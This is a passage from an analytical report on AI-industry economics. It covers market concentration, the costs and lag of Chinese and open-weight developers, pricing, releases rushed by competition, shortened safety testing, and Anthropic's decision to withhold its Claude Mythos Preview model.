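| $30 billion | 10 | 3, spending $10 billion each |
| $300 billion | 100 | 3, spending $100 billion each |

Suppose the second market has just grown to $300 billion, and the three companies still spend $10 billion each on research and earn $100 billion each in gross profit. If one of them doubles its spending to $20 billion, its gross profit rises to $176 billion, a gain of $76 billion for an extra $10 billion. The others have to respond, and all three keep raising their spending until each spends $100 billion, when another dollar of research brings in less than a dollar.

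A fourth company now has no good option. If it spends $10 billion, which would have matched the leaders in the smaller market, it earns $3 billion. If it spends $100 billion, each of the four companies earns $75 billion and loses money.

The result depends on how strongly customers respond to spending. If a company that spent twice as much as its rival earned only 2.3 times as much, the market would have room for six companies. If it earned only twice as much, the number of companies could grow with the market, without a fixed limit. Real markets don't follow this calculation exactly, and Sutton claimed only that concentration can't fall below a certain level, however large the market becomes.

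Sutton tested the idea on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Industries that advertised little, such as salt and sugar, could be much less concentrated in larger countries. But a few companies dominated heavily advertised industries, such as breakfast cereals, even in the largest countries.

### How well the theory fits AI

Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek reach a similar conclusion about AI in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023). They argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Their argument relies more than Sutton's on economies of scale, which arise because a developer can spread the fixed cost of training over any number of customers. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), they describe fierce competition among the leading developers but still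 warn that the market could tip towards one of them.

They mostly look to governments to prevent this. Competition authorities should keep the market open to newcomers and stop a leading developer from extending its power into the products that other companies build on its models. If competition remains weak, regulators should set standards for the quality and safety of the most capable models.

Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes a feedback loop in which compute leads to better models, better models attract customers, and customers' payments buy more compute. Anthropic's growth fits this pattern well. Inflection's models did well on tests, but too few people used Pi to keep the loop going.

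Inflection's experience also fits poorly with Sutton's theory, which assumes that quality wins customers. Inflection was competing with ChatGPT, which was already famous, and with Microsoft and Google, which could put their chatbots in front of people who used their other products. Meta and SpaceX spent enormous sums without reaching the leading group, so spending doesn't reliably buy quality either. The weaker the links between spending and quality, and between quality and customers, the more developers the market has room for.

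Copying could weaken them further, because a developer that can cheaply match a leader's model a few months later doesn't need the leader's budget. Several Chinese companies have come close to doing this.

Differences between customers also matter. Sutton's *Technology and Market Structure* (1998) explains why some research-heavy industries still have many companies. Makers of flow meters, for example, use different technologies for different purposes, so a better meter of one type takes few customers from makers of the others. Mistral is similarly betting that customers who want control will accept a weaker model. It could lose them if general models become so much better that control no longer makes up for the difference, or if leading developers offer more control themselves.

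### New developers that raise billions

People often reply that high costs can't be much of a barrier, because investors keep giving billions of dollars to new developers that don't yet have a product.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company had raised $3 billion by April 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion, although it planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025. Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight models. In March 2026 Yann LeCun, previously chief AI scientist at Meta, raised about $1 billion for AMI Labs, which is trying a different approach from today's language models.

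Sutskever has argued that such sums go further than they seem to, because larger developers spend much of their money on inference, sales staff and product features, while his company can put nearly everything into research. Comparing total budgets does exaggerate the gap in research spending, but the gap is still large. Spread over three years, $3 billion is $1 billion a year, a fifth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. To compete, a small developer would have to choose its experiments much better or find a method that needs less compute.

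Thinking Machines' first product, released in October 2025, helped customers adapt existing open-weight models, which was more modest than selling a leading model of its own. Both Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence have also lost founders to larger rivals. Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in 2025. Andrew Tulloch left Thinking Machines for Meta later that year, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz left it for OpenAI in January 2026. A large developer that hires a few key people this way doesn't need to buy a licence or pay investors, and competition authorities have even less to review.

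The funding rounds show that well-known researchers can still enter the market, but not that their companies can stay in it. Inflection raised $1.3 billion nine months before its staff left for Microsoft. Sutton's theory is about companies that must eventually earn back what they spend, and investors can postpone that for years. Investors may also expect to get their money back through a deal like Inflection's, in which case their investment is weak evidence that the company can compete alone.

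Anthropic is better evidence for the reply. It started in 2021 with little revenue and a lot of investors' money, and five years later it earned more than OpenAI. But it spent only $433 million on compute in 2023, which several of the new developers could afford. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending that much on compute every four days.

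## DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai: staying close at lower cost

The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) have competed on small budgets more successfully than Inflection or Adept. They publish the weights of many of their best models, which usually trail the strongest American models by months rather than years.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

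DeepSeek grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. In its December 2024 technical report on its V3 model, DeepSeek estimated the training cost at $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Training took about eight weeks on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules.

The figure is an estimate of what one successful training run would have cost on rented machines. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, the cost of running V3 for users and the price of the chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $60 million, although DeepSeek could reuse them for other models.

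In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and technology shares fell sharply. Many people compared the $5.6 million cost of V3's final training run with the billions that American developers were spending. OpenAI spent nearly 900 times as much on research compute in 2024, but that covered several models, and only 10% of it went on final training runs. If the final run's share of V3's research compute was between OpenAI's 10% and the 23% that Denain and Wu estimated for MiniMax, DeepSeek spent between $24 million and $56 million on research compute for V3.

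That is still very little, but DeepSeek was catching up with older models. SemiAnalysis gives V3 a combined benchmark score of 94.1, just below the 95.5 it gives OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier. On a different index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, V3 matches an Anthropic model that was almost ten months old.

### The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai provide better evidence of what it costs to stay close to the leading developers, because their accounts cover the whole business. The table gives the figures behind Epoch AI's comparison of the two companies with Anthropic. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

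| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, all of 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Total costs | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Loss (costs minus revenue) | 5,200 | 261 | 285 |
| Research compute at a full-year pace | 4,100 | 189 | 366 |

On an annualized basis, Anthropic spent 11 times as much on research compute as Z.ai and 22 times as much as MiniMax. But for each dollar of revenue, MiniMax spent $2.68 on research compute and Z.ai spent $6.78, compared with $0.91 for Anthropic. Although staying close to the leaders costs far less than leading, MiniMax and Z.ai still couldn't pay for it from sales.

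Their position has improved since. MiniMax's revenue nearly quadrupled to $116.6 million in the first half of 2026, according to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Z.ai's rose fivefold to 953.9 million yuan, about $142 million, according to Zhipu AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Z.ai spent 2.2 times its revenue on research and development, including salaries, down from more than eight times a year earlier. MiniMax spent about 2.5 times its revenue.

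Both still made large losses. MiniMax lost $358.0 million, or $293.0 million on its own adjusted measure, according to Quartr's *MiniMax Group (100) H1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Mo and Baptista reported in *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* that Z.ai lost 2 billion yuan, about $300 million.

The gap in compute spending has probably widened. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 11 times as much on compute for research and inference as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In the first half of 2026 its compute bill was 11 times the two companies' total spending on research and on serving customers. That total includes salaries and other costs, so the ratio for compute alone must be higher.

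### Where the savings come from

Estimates of the compute used for individual models give an idea of the total saving. The table uses data from Epoch AI, whose capabilities index combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Released | Training computation (trillion trillion operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
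| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open-weight) | August 2025 | 4.9 | 141 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and used roughly an eleventh of the computation. The difference in their scores is well within the margin of error. Epoch AI calls its computation figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, so the true gap in computation could be much larger or smaller. Grok 4's result suggests that a developer can use a lot of computation without getting a better model.

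Better algorithms account for part of the saving. OpenAI's open-weight model scored 15 points above the original GPT-4 with less than a quarter of the computation, although it may also have learned from the outputs of stronger models. But better algorithms also help the leaders. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given result, a follower can reach last year's level at half the cost, while the leader can use it to build a stronger model.

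Followers don't seem to find such methods faster than leaders do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that large developers can test more ideas, and that some methods save more in larger training runs. DeepSeek has invented important methods, including a way to reduce the memory a model needs for long texts. It published them, so richer competitors can use them too.

A follower also knows which results are possible, and can often learn how the leader achieved them by reading publications or hiring the leader's researchers. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers released their own within months. DeepSeek's R1 used about a tenth of o1's computation, though the figure for o1 is little more than a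 guess.

If this knowledge spared followers most failed experiments, final training runs should take up a much larger share of their research compute than of OpenAI's. But Z.ai's share was 12%, barely above OpenAI's 10%, and even MiniMax used more than three quarters of its research compute for other things. This suggests that followers still have to do a lot of research themselves. The comparison isn't conclusive, because knowing what works could reduce the compute needed for experiments and final runs by the same proportion.

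Cheaper chips can explain only a little of the lower cost. If a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, a developer that trains its model six months later saves about 12%. Chinese developers may not save even that much, because American export controls restrict their access to the best chips. Some rent capacity abroad or use smuggled chips, and Z.ai is moving more of its work to Chinese chips.

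The most disputed saving comes from distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. DeepSeek did this openly, using R1's answers to train several smaller Qwen models from Alibaba. The version with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) scored 94.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against R1's 97.3%. The gap was wider on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, at 62.1% against 71.5%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond. Distillation therefore seems to transfer narrow skills more easily than broad knowledge.

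Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, doesn't take much data. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI says MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the computation a follower needs several-fold, but by less than tenfold. Distillation can't replace the trial-and-error training that models need to reason well on many kinds of task, and a leader can prevent it by keeping its best model private.

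The newsletter *Interconnects* doubts that distillation played more than a small part in Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. K3 ranked third on one general index and first in a comparison of models for building websites, which *Interconnects* attributes to Moonshot's good work on data, algorithms and training tasks. Moonshot's training data is not public, so this is an outsider's judgement based on the model's quality. Still, distillation alone seems unlikely to produce a model that beats most of the models it might have been distilled from.

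Lower pay also helps. Junior researchers earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek and around $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. This saves little overall, because staff accounted for only 15% of costs at MiniMax and 23% at Z.ai.

### How far behind they are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days earlier a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. By 3 December, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

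The lag had been only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights. It grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so measurements from a release day show the lag at its smallest. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so being American doesn't seem to help.

In cybersecurity the gap is about twice as long. Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

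Models only a few months apart can have very different abilities. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe a British and American government test in which models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The best closed models exploited about 20 to run code of their own choosing, while Kimi K3 did this with none. In a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would have got less out of them.

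It is unclear whether the gap is closing. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. But Epoch AI's average gap in general ability grew from about three months in October 2025 to four months in May 2026. Dborin's blog post *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted the date the gap would close. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date.

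Scores on public benchmarks probably make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Developers can train their models for public tests, and the questions can end up in training data by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public and eight private benchmarks, and finds that open models lag by four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones.

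Raschka's method also excludes models that leaders have built but not released. If Anthropic finishes a model and keeps it private for three months, its measured lead is three months shorter than its real one. Benchmarks also leave out much of what business customers pay for, such as reliable service, legal guarantees and trust in how a supplier handles their data.

### Prices and switching

A follower can reduce a leader's income without winning many customers. Once customers can get similar quality for much less, the leader has to cut its price or sell something better.

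The most detailed evidence comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which combines prices and usage for hundreds of models on OpenRouter with records of which models business customers used on Microsoft's cloud. Both sources cover software that calls a model automatically, but not subscriptions to apps such as ChatGPT. OpenRouter's users are mostly young technology companies, and it handles just under 1% of the market, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025).

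The price of GPT-4-level quality fell about 1,000-fold in two years. Yet the average price customers paid stayed roughly level through 2025, at around $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. As computation got cheaper, customers moved to better models instead of paying less for the old ones.

Open-weight models cost almost 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark score. Any company with enough chips can host an open-weight model, and more than 20 companies sell access to some of these models, which pushes prices towards the cost of running them. Developers of closed models mostly avoided such price competition. They rarely changed the price of an existing model, and Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at almost the same price as its predecessor.

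Despite the discount, open-weight models handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025. Their share rose to 45% in August and fell back to 25% by December, after xAI released a cheap and popular closed model for programming. Because open-weight models cost less per token, their share of spending must have been even smaller.

Customers switched models quickly. The ten most popular models in December 2025 had about 60% of all usage, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point during the year.

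But many of these moves were upgrades between models from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose, and rivals' models lost very little usage. On Microsoft's cloud, more than half of businesses used a single model in any given month. Most of the others did over 90% of their work with one model and seemed only to be trying out the rest.

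Demirer and colleagues measured how usage responds to price among companies that host the same open-weight model. When a host charged 1% less, its usage rose by about 1.11%. A 10% price cut would therefore raise a host's usage by about 12% and its revenue by only 1%. This usage response is surprisingly small, given that customers can get the identical model elsewhere.

Usage across the whole market should respond less to price cuts, because a host's new customers come partly from other hosts. If usage rose by only 0.5% for each 1% cut, a 10% cut by every company would reduce total revenue by about 5%. But the estimate covers day-to-day changes, and over a year or two businesses may find many new uses for cheaper models. Usage has grown enormously as prices have fallen. The estimate also can't show how many customers would leave Anthropic for Moonshot at a given price difference, which is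 what the leaders most need to know.

The price advantage of open-weight models at the top of the market looks smaller in 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open-weight model was three index points behind the leader and cost 60% as much. This compares only two models, whereas the 90% discount was an average over many. Still, it fits other signs that followers can now charge more. Z.ai's token price rose by 83% in the first three months of the year, according to a JP Morgan analyst quoted in China Daily (2026).

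Z.ai's gross margin nevertheless fell, from 50% in the first half of 2025 to 26% a year later. Its sales may have shifted from custom projects to cloud access, which uses more compute. By August, rivals including Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot were cutting their prices, so Z.ai may find it hard to raise its own again.

Leading developers have started to cut prices too, as Anthropic did in September. Competition from OpenAI, from China or from both could explain Anthropic's cuts, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

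### How long the advantage lasts

Even a three-month lead can be worth a lot. MiniMax and Z.ai together earned about $259 million in the first half of 2026. Anthropic took in roughly that much every day and a half in the third quarter. Model quality is one reason for the difference, but Anthropic also has more compute to serve customers, and many Western businesses are wary of Chinese suppliers. The figures exclude what other companies earn by hosting Chinese models.

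Most customers don't need the best model for everything. On OpenRouter, about 90% of tokens in December 2025 went to models that scored clearly below the top. Programmers used much stronger models than translators did, and paid more per token. A leader's extra income therefore depends on a few kinds of demanding work, and it shrinks as cheaper models become good enough for that work. Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open-weight models are always catching up.

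On this evidence, large spending on research mainly gives a developer a short lead, which it must keep spending to maintain. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half a year, so a lead bought three months later costs 19% to 37% more. If Anthropic stopped improving its models, followers would probably match its current best within months, and the price of that level of quality would then fall quickly.

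Sutton's theory depends on a link between spending and quality, which copying weakens. But followers haven't yet turned similar quality into similar sales, so some of the advantages the leaders have bought may last longer than their lead on benchmarks. Businesses that have built their software around one developer's models often wait for that developer's next version instead of switching.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may also pull ahead by training models directly on feedback from users. A company that only publishes weights gets little of this feedback, because its models run on other people's machines. But the article also predicts that open-weight models will win more of the repetitive work that businesses automate, where a cheap model that does one job well is enough.

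## Releases brought forward because of a rival: Google in 2023, OpenAI in 2025

If a lead over rivals lasts only a few months, a developer has good reason to hurry its next model. In three well-known cases, a rich or leading developer released something soon after a rival's success.

| Rival's release | Response | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Google announces Bard, 6 February 2023 | 68 |
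| DeepSeek's R1, 20 January 2025 | OpenAI releases o3-mini, 31 January | 11 |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2, 11 December | 23 |

A major model takes longer than 11 or 23 days to build, so a rival's success can only change the release date of one that is already finished or nearly finished. The important fact in each case is how far that date moved.

### Google's unreleased chatbot

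Google had a working chatbot long before ChatGPT. *Google AI in search* (2023), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who later founded Character.AI, built it more than two years before Bard's launch. It also reports that executives feared releasing the chatbot could damage Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in over $200 billion a year.

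Google was cautious partly for commercial reasons. A chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and wrong answers would do more harm to a company that people trusted for facts than to a start-up. Google could wait because it didn't need the income from a new product.

Shortly after ChatGPT came out, Google declared a "code red" and asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help, according to Search Engine Land. At a staff meeting in December, chief executive Sundar Pichai and AI head Jeff Dean still warned of the "reputational risk" of releasing an AI tool too early, according to techyes' *Google rushed bard announcement report*. Less than two months later, Pichai announced Bard, a day before Microsoft was due to present a version of its Bing search engine that used ChatGPT's technology. Bard ran on LaMDA, a language model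 Google already had (Fortune, 2023).

Google's advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost nearly $100 billion of market value in a day. An employee wrote that "pushing Bard to market in a panic" had confirmed investors' fears about the company. Alphabet lost no cash when its share price fell, and it had about $114 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2022. But the fall shows that investors can punish a company for rushing a release as well as for delaying one.

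Google also appears to have given safety less weight. Employees warned against the launch in February, and Google overruled a formal risk assessment in March, the month Bard opened to the public, according to Tech.co's *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI*. Jen Gennai, the manager responsible for the review, said a group of senior leaders had approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards.

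Competition almost certainly led Google to release its chatbot earlier. Google's reasons for waiting still applied, and the main change since autumn 2022 was ChatGPT. Google had begun letting small groups try LaMDA in 2022, so a wider release may have been coming anyway. In October 2025, Pichai said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later. He may have understated the delay, since Google had already waited two years.

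### What OpenAI changed after R1

On the evening of 27 January 2025, hours after technology shares fell, Altman called R1 "an impressive model" for its price and promised that OpenAI would deliver much better models. He ended his post, which The Hill quoted, with "we will pull up some releases", meaning that OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but R1 probably had little to do with the date. On 17 January, before R1 came out, Altman wrote that o3-mini was finished and would be available in about two weeks, and it arrived exactly two weeks later. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* suggested that the promised releases might also include o3, the larger model in the same family. OpenAI released the full o3 on 16 April, nearly four months after first showing it, so that release doesn't look rushed either.

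Altman didn't say which releases he meant. OpenAI may have brought forward smaller products or features, but he had an obvious reason to reassure investors that day. His post is better evidence that OpenAI felt pressure than that it changed its timetable.

R1 had a clearer effect on what kind of model OpenAI released. Within days, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" by keeping its models closed, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). In August, OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since 2019. It had postponed them in July to run more safety tests. A developer under pressure can evidently still delay a release, though this delay was easier than most because OpenAI earns little from a model anyone can download and can't take one back if something is wrong with it.

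### OpenAI's "code red"

Gemini 3 Pro came out five days after OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and scored more than three points higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index. On 1 December 2025, Altman told staff in a memo that there would be a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and that other projects, including AI agents and advertising, would have to wait, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Goldman (2025) compared OpenAI's response with Google's "code red" three years earlier, when OpenAI was the threat.

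GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December and scored 153.3, almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's 153.1. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, denied that the memo explained the release date. She said the extra resources had helped but the model had been in development for "many months", according to Kahn's *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025). Business customers had been testing it for several weeks, so a working version existed before the memo.

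The Verge's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* gives a different account, in which the model was ready and competitive pressure moved its release from later in December to around the 9th. The two accounts could both be true, since OpenAI could have spent months on the model and then brought the date forward by a week or two. If the original date was in December, the change was at most 20 days. Some employees reportedly wanted more time to improve the model, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'*.

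The short gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is, on its own, weak evidence that OpenAI rushed GPT-5.2. The gap was 28 days, compared with 98 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but OpenAI also left 28 days between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 in early 2026, when there was no known emergency.

The memo probably had a larger effect on OpenAI's other work. Advertising in ChatGPT didn't start until February 2026. OpenAI could put off this income because investors were covering its cash burn, and in that sense its funding helped it respond faster. Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared and that he expected to end the "code red" in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*.

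### Less time for safety testing

The best evidence on testing time comes from a Financial Times report of April 2025. OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its 2023 release but less than a week with some later models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called the change "reckless" and said OpenAI should be getting more cautious as models improved.

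OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its tests faster. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. That answer is only partly reassuring, because the framework now allows OpenAI to relax some of its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly announces the change and judges that it won't meaningfully raise the overall risk.

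The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the change, because GPT-4 was a new generation of model and many later releases were smaller updates that needed fewer new tests. A week of automated testing may also cover more than a week of manual testing. But a newer model can do more harm if something goes wrong, and human testers need time to find some dangerous abilities. The report also doesn't show that any particular rival caused the cuts.

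OpenAI had far less money in 2022 and early 2023, when it spent six months testing GPT-4, than in 2025, so lack of money can't explain why the companies brought these releases forward. In 2023 OpenAI had a long lead. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for about a year, and that no later model has stayed there for much more than three months. A developer loses much less by testing for six months when nobody else is about to release a comparable model.

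Simo said of GPT-5.2 that OpenAI releases a model only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety procedures. Customers tested the model for several weeks, but mainly to check how well it did their work, so their testing doesn't show whether staff had enough time for those procedures.

### Have the intervals between releases shortened?

Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted the major releases of seven developers from March 2023 to mid-July 2026. The average time between major releases fell every year at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

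| Average days between major releases | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| OpenAI | 103 | 52 | 35 |

Across all seven developers, a new model appeared every 38 days in 2023 and every 8 days in 2026. This is much weaker evidence that individual developers sped up, because more of them were releasing models. Ten companies that each release a model every two months together release one every six days.

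The figures for individual companies also depend on what counts as a major release. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) gives Anthropic's average gap between releases in the first half of 2026 as 46 days, not 29, falling to 26 days after that.

Following one product line avoids some of this difficulty. Anthropic released four versions of Claude Opus between May 2025 and February 2026, an average of 86 days apart. The next four, up to Opus 5.5 in September, came an average of 57 days apart. Anthropic has therefore sped up, but part of the fall in Segreto's figures must come from its additional product lines, such as Fable.

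Smaller releases explain some of the rest, because developers now publish many improvements as they go instead of saving them for one large release. Segreto points out that a developer can make this change only once. But capabilities have also improved faster. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year before then. If OpenAI improved at the same rate as the leading models, it gained about 1.7 points per release at its 2024 release pace and about 1.3 at its 2026 pace, when releases were almost three times as frequent.

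Budgets also grew much larger over the same period. Anthropic will probably spend more than 60 times as much on compute in 2026 as it did in 2023. Money alone does not seem to explain the shorter intervals, since Google and Meta had plenty of it too. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) found in June that Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up while Google, Meta and DeepSeek were not, apart from a late burst of releases at Google.

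That contrast has since weakened. Both SwiftAlerts and Segreto wrote that Meta had released no leading model since April 2025, although its Muse Spark came out in April 2026. Meta then released three updates between July and early September, about four weeks apart.

The use of AI in research may be another cause. According to Anthropic figures reported by 新智元, Claude could lead less than 1% of the company's AI research work without human help in February 2026, but 26% by August. Money could still be a cause too, because AI systems need compute to do research, and a larger budget allows more use of them. SwiftAlerts also mentions better management or a decision to release more often. Release dates alone aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

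Competition is easiest to see in the choice of release dates. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released new models or updates within three days. Altman said that every developer was speeding up and that people were back from their summer holidays, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026). *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September. Either company could have had a model ready and waited for a good moment to release it, since neither could have built one in response that day.

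Developers may also have held back a little before that. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) described an apparent pause among the leading developers in mid-August, while the White House was planning to vet their strongest models before release. The September releases ended the pause within two weeks. The holidays Altman mentioned may explain as much of it as caution does.

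### What a delay costs a rich developer

Pichai had said that Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google's next flagship model, would arrive in June 2026, but Google still hadn't released it by 3 September. According to Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, Google had discarded several candidates because they didn't improve enough on Flash, its smaller and cheaper line. Flash also takes less of Google's scarce compute to improve than Pro does.

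Unlike with Bard, Google chose to miss a public deadline rather than release a model it thought too weak. The delay did little harm to its finances, because Google Cloud kept growing quickly and customers could use the new Flash model while they waited.

Google's standing suffered. By early September its best model ranked tenth on a widely used index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, publicly mocked it with "gemini who?". Shazeer had left for OpenAI in June, less than two years after Google's expensive deal to bring him back. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic at about the same time. SwiftAlerts takes these departures as a sign that researchers prefer developers that release quickly. Two departures are weak evidence for this, and OpenAI and Anthropic could also offer shares ahead of an expected stock market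 listing.

Google then sped up, and by 18 November it had released four models in seven weeks, the last of them Gemini 4 Neon. Neon scored one point higher on an index than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Carbon had ranked first on that index three weeks earlier, but Neon ranked third, behind new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google may have been responding to rivals, or several delayed projects may have finished at once. Neon's small gain at a lower cost fits competition for customers better than a research breakthrough.

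The lead on Epoch AI's index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Customers move to new models at a similar speed. A model on Vercel has a half-life of six weeks, according to Cawley's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026).

Segreto goes too far in concluding that a developer that slows down will lose its business customers within a quarter. Demirer and colleagues found on OpenRouter that many customers who leave an old model take up a newer one from the same company, so the half-life mostly measures how quickly customers replace old models. It doesn't show how many would switch to a rival if their usual supplier had nothing new to offer. Google's experience that summer suggests that many would wait a few months, at least if they had a good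 cheaper model in the meantime.

Google therefore had enough money to survive both delays, but researchers still left and investors worried. The same summer would have been harder for OpenAI, which depends on new funding. Even a delay that lost it few customers could have left it short of money for compute.

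## Claude Mythos Preview: a leading developer holds back its strongest model

Google delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro because its candidates were too weak. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had held back a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was too good at breaking into computer systems. It was Anthropic's strongest model yet, and the company's other models were selling very well, so the case is a good test of whether a leading developer can afford to delay a release.

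### Who could use the model

News of Claude Mythos Preview leaked in March, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and said it had no plans to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Software makers need time to repair such flaws, and attackers with the same model could exploit them in the meantime.

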